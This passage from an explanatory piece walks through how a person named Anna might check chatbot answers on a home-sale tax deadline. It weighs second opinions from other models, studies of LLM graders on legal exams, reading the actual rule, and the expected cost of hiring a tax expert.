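| Deadline left out | If the omission was a slip | If the other model thinks of it | Only if someone looks for it | The best chance |

Suppose the model miscounts in 20% of its answers. If it miscounts in the first answer, a second has an 80% chance of being right and therefore different from the first. Anna would then know to check the dates, but not which answer to believe.

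If the model recalls the wrong rule every time, a second model may reveal the mistake, unless it has learned the same one. The second model may also be a poor judge of the first one's work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded other models' answers to a Polish legal exam. Although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave much higher marks for legal content than the human examiners did. The automatic grader in the Colombian study was too strict instead, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human team did. A model can therefore be useful for comparing systems even if it can't be trusted to grade a particular answer.

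The text of the current rule determines what the rule is, even if most writers believe otherwise. Anna or her adviser has to read it, not just confirm that the cited law exists, because most of the bad citations in the Colombian test pointed to real laws. The text doesn't cover when she moved out or that her sale might be delayed, so someone also has to apply the two-in-five-years test to her dates and work out how long she can wait to sell.

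A tax expert is the most likely to raise that question unprompted, because advising clients includes noticing risks the clients have not mentioned. Experts make mistakes too, as the professors' answers showed, so an expert who checks the current rule is safer than one who relies on memory.

The cost of an error can help Anna decide how much checking is worthwhile. If her profit is $250,000 and she would owe 15% of it in tax, missing the deadline would cost her $37,500. If an expert charges $500 and would certainly prevent that loss, the fee is worth paying if the chance of the loss is above 500/37,500, or about 1.3%. Agreement between two chatbots is not enough to show that the risk is below that threshold.
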